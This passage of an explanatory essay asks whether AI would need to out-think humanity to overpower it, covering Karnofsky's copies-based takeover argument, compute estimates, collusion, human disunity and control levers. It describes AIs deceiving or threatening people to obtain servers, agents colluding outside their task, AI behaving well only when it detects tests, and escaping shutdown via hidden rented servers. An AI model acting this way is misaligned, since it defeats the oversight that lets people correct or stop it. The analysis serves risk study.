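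Such a trial would be very expensive, and one firm's result would be weak evidence about others. It would also be hard to keep the two sides separate, since a well-run firm would already use AI and the agents would need people to sign contracts and handle equipment. Evidence may come from the market before it comes from researchers. If companies run almost entirely by AI compete with ordinary ones for several years, investors could compare their profits, failures and accidents.

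## Whether AI would need to be smarter than humanity to overpower it

An AI could beat every human group at forecasting, mathematics and business strategy and still have no power over them. It might also gain power without being smarter than they are. Overpowering humanity means taking control of what people depend on, against their will, which is different from giving better answers than people can produce together. Smallpox has no intelligence, yet it killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, so doing humanity terrible harm doesn't require out-thinking it.

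### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later turned to the risks of AI, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI at roughly human level would be enough. He leaves aside whether AIs would want to attack people and asks only whether an attack could succeed. By "defeat" he means that AIs would kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Bostrom and others had argued that a superintelligence could do this by inventing weapons, manipulating people and breaking into computers. Karnofsky takes that argument seriously, but he needs only AIs that can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do. His argument has five steps:

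1. Training such an AI takes vastly more computing than running it.
2. Whoever trains the first one can therefore use the same computing power to run an enormous number of copies.
3. The copies can earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to fit more copies on each machine, until they rival the human population.
4. Some of them obtain servers and property that people can't shut down.
5. If the copies coordinate against people, they can build or seize enough weapons and equipment to win.

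The size of the first population comes from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing that such an AI might need. Karnofsky assumed that the AI would arrive around 2036, take $10^{30}$ operations to train and need $10^{14}$ operations per second to run:

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}$$

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. If training had taken only three months, the same machines could run more than a billion copies at once. Even 300 million would be over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel in 2022, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

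For the fourth step, the AIs might persuade, deceive, pay or threaten people into renting servers and buying land for them, so that humans legally owned everything. They might also make a company believe that its machines were earning money for it. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack Earth using only the internet. No single AI has to think of anything a clever human couldn't, because the argument depends on the AIs' numbers and their acting together.

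### How many copies the hardware could run

Karnofsky's count now looks too high for a single developer. At 2021 prices, $10^{30}$ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of annual world GDP. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that the hardware OpenAI had for running its models could perform about $10^{25}$ operations a day. At that rate, $10^{30}$ operations would take about 270 years. If each copy needed $10^{14}$ operations per second, as Karnofsky assumed, the hardware could run about 1.2 million copies at once.

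Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, preferred to count text. It estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's programming tasks, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. These "workers" could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, so they were much less capable than 7 million human employees.

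Epoch AI's more recent *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open models. The upper figure for leading models is more than half of Karnofsky's 300 million, but many companies and governments would share the chips.

The number could rise quickly. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once AI does as much research as humans do, its research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued, partly because more efficient models would let the same hardware run more copies. The exact number matters less than it seems to, though, because ten million copies that worked together on weapons and hacking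 might be much more dangerous than a billion that disagreed and so achieved nothing.

### Time, factories and electricity

Even if the copies exist, it isn't obvious what they could accomplish in a year. A commodity trader who suddenly received a million new staff would not know what to do with most of them. New drugs need trials, and new weapons need factories and tests. Rivals might also build similar AI within a year or two, before the first population had turned its ideas into anything physical.

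These delays make a sudden victory unlikely, but Karnofsky expects the AIs to be patient. In his main scenario they behave well for years, because people find them profitable and so do most of the work of multiplying them and connecting them to robots and weapons. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars also have warning signs, and people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

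Competition between states might even lead to the safe base he describes. A government that feared foreign sabotage could protect its AI in a secret, fortified site with its own power station. Those protections would also make the AI harder to shut down if it turned against its owners.

AIs would also depend on industries that people run. Advanced AI chips need specialised processors, memory and packaging, and Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of suitable memory and packaging in 2025. Epoch AI also notes that output can grow only if the companies in the supply chain expand together. AIs that killed everyone before they could run this chain themselves would soon lack spare parts and electricity.

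But keeping existing machines running takes few people. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, cites estimates that a typical large data centre costs about $8.2 billion to build and employs only 50 to 150 people once it is running. The AIs would need many more workers in power stations and factories, but they could pay or threaten these workers instead of killing them, as occupying armies have done with farmers and railway workers. Dependence on people is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a quick massacre than to doubt a gradual takeover.

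### Whether the AIs would be on the same side

People would have AI too. Much of the world's AI hardware lies outside the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI accounted for 20–30% of it in 2025. If one company's AI attacked, the rest of the world might have more hardware to defend itself with than the attacker had.

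Karnofsky replies that this balance of power fails if the defenders' AIs join the attack. He says the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That is true only if the AIs share a goal or can strike a deal. He assumes this at the start because he is asking whether such an alliance would win.

Copies of one model have the same training and can probably predict each other well, which should help them cooperate. But identical copies can still have incompatible goals. If each copy's goal is to keep *itself* running and there is room for only one, they are rivals. Copies that obey whoever is using them will work for opposite sides in any human conflict. Copies that go on learning may also become less alike, and models from different companies have less in common from the start.

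The evidence so far is mixed on whether AIs would conspire or monitor each other. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately but coordinated outside their task. But in the simulated mathematics conference, some agents tried to report the cheats. Developers can't safely assume either behavior.

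Loyal AI would help more against some attacks than others. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace in computer security, where AI can speed up both. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Even if a defending AI designed the vaccine in an hour, those steps would still take time.

### Humanity is not one side

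An attacking AI would not face all human intelligence and resources at once, because people have never pooled them. Suppose a hostile AI has copies in ten countries, and stopping it requires all ten to switch off their large data centres. If each is 90% likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. The real chance could be lower, since each government would worry that its rivals were keeping their machines on. The AI could also offer to help one government defeat another in exchange for protection. Chan and colleagues warn that a country that saw a rival gaining a decisive lead in AI might take or threaten pre-emptive action, so countries could be fighting each other when they needed to cooperate against the AI.

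Division does have one advantage, because an AI facing nearly 200 states and their many armies and local authorities would have to deceive or defeat a large number of them separately, and one that saw through the deception could warn the rest. If there were a single world government, an attacker that captured its leaders or its communications might capture everything.

To overpower humanity, an AI would therefore need to be stronger only than whatever coalition actually formed against it in time.

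### Better judgement without power

An AI can also be smarter than people and still be unable to overpower them. Suppose a health ministry's AI correctly predicts an epidemic and recommends closing schools, but the minister refuses because an election is near. If the AI can only write reports, it can't close the schools itself. To gain power, it would need people who follow its advice, money to pay them, or direct control of equipment.

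Physical resources also limit what good judgement can achieve. A strong chess player can give a beginner an extra queen and still win, but nobody can win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Genewein and colleagues write that ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and the difficulty of some computations would limit it too. They add that even AI far beyond human level might not be able to cure ageing, rearrange matter with tiny robots or restore the climate.

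Such limits rule out particular methods but may leave other ways to reach the goal. A machine making a trillion guesses a second would need about five billion billion years to try half the possible values of a random 128-bit password, however intelligent it was. But it might get the password in an afternoon by deceiving an employee who knew it. Chan and colleagues likewise list persuading key decision-makers as one way someone with privileged access to advanced AI could threaten institutions.

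### Corporations as a precedent

Some people find it reassuring that governments have mostly kept corporations under control. Whether or not corporations count as superintelligent, they can do many things that no individual can. Arbital explains why governments could still control them. A corporation deals with rivals of its own size, larger alliances, governments, trading partners and an opinionated public, all of whom think as fast as its managers do. Its managers can also go to prison. If employees murdered a rival's chief executive, they would take the legal risk while much of the gain went to other people.

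| What restrains a corporation | Would it restrain AI? |
|---|---|
| Rivals of similar strength | Yes, while several AIs are close in ability and don't collude |
| Regulators who think at the same speed | Only if they have fast AI that they can trust |
| Managers who fear punishment | It may restrain the developer's managers, but not obviously the AI |
| Staff who have their own interests | Only if copies differ, or the work still needs many people |
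| Suppliers it can't do without | Yes at first, but less as AI runs more of the factories |

Speed is probably the biggest difference. If an AI thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a two-month lead over its nearest rival gives it about 17 years of thinking time. Experiments and construction would not speed up as much, so the lead would produce less than 17 years of human progress. But the AI could still do a great deal of planning in the time a human committee takes to meet twice. Chan and colleagues argue that companies, states and parts of a government can restrain one another only if none is far better than the rest at planning and acting.

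The need for human staff might also shrink. Rulers have always relied on soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, who can refuse to cooperate. Chan and colleagues point out that if these jobs were automated, seizing power would require the support of fewer people. That applies to a human dictator with obedient AI as much as to an AI acting for itself.

History is also less reassuring than this argument suggests. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a London trading company, ruled much of India with an army of around 200,000, most of them Indian soldiers. Its directors gained this power through money, ships, trained troops and the exploitation of rivalries between Indian rulers, without out-thinking the whole of India. The British Parliament gradually tightened its control over the company and took over its territories in 1858. Parliament could take decades to do this because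 the company moved no faster than Parliament did.

### What people could still use

If AI out-thought humanity while people still controlled the physical world, people would be somewhat like prison guards, who can hold a prisoner smarter than any of them because they have the keys.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If a developer lost control of its AI or refused to act, the hardware's owners could therefore still cut the power. Cutting the power works only while people know where the AI's copies are running. An escaped AI could rent servers under a false name and make more copies of itself, so guarding it leaves far less room for error than guarding a human prisoner.

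People can also test an AI in ways they couldn't test a prisoner. They can put copies of it in thousands of staged situations, read the records and go back to an earlier version if they find a problem. An AI that recognised the tests might behave well only during them, so testers would need some situations it couldn't tell from real ones.

An AI would lose much of the benefit of thinking fast if humans controlled how quickly it could act. If two engineers had to approve every change it made to a power grid, it could plan for what felt like months but couldn't act until they had reviewed the change. The engineers might still approve a harmful plan that they didn't understand, so they would do better to allow only changes they could check or reverse. But a company that insists on waiting for approval may lose customers to one that doesn't. Human disunity is therefore a problem even before any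 AI attacks, because each group has a reason to give up control a little sooner than its rivals.

All these advantages depend on people being able to manage without the AI for a while. That may become harder, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A city that uses AI to run its water supply can switch the AI off safely only if enough trained staff can still operate the pumps by hand. The city would have to pay those staff and let them practise through years when the AI did the job better.
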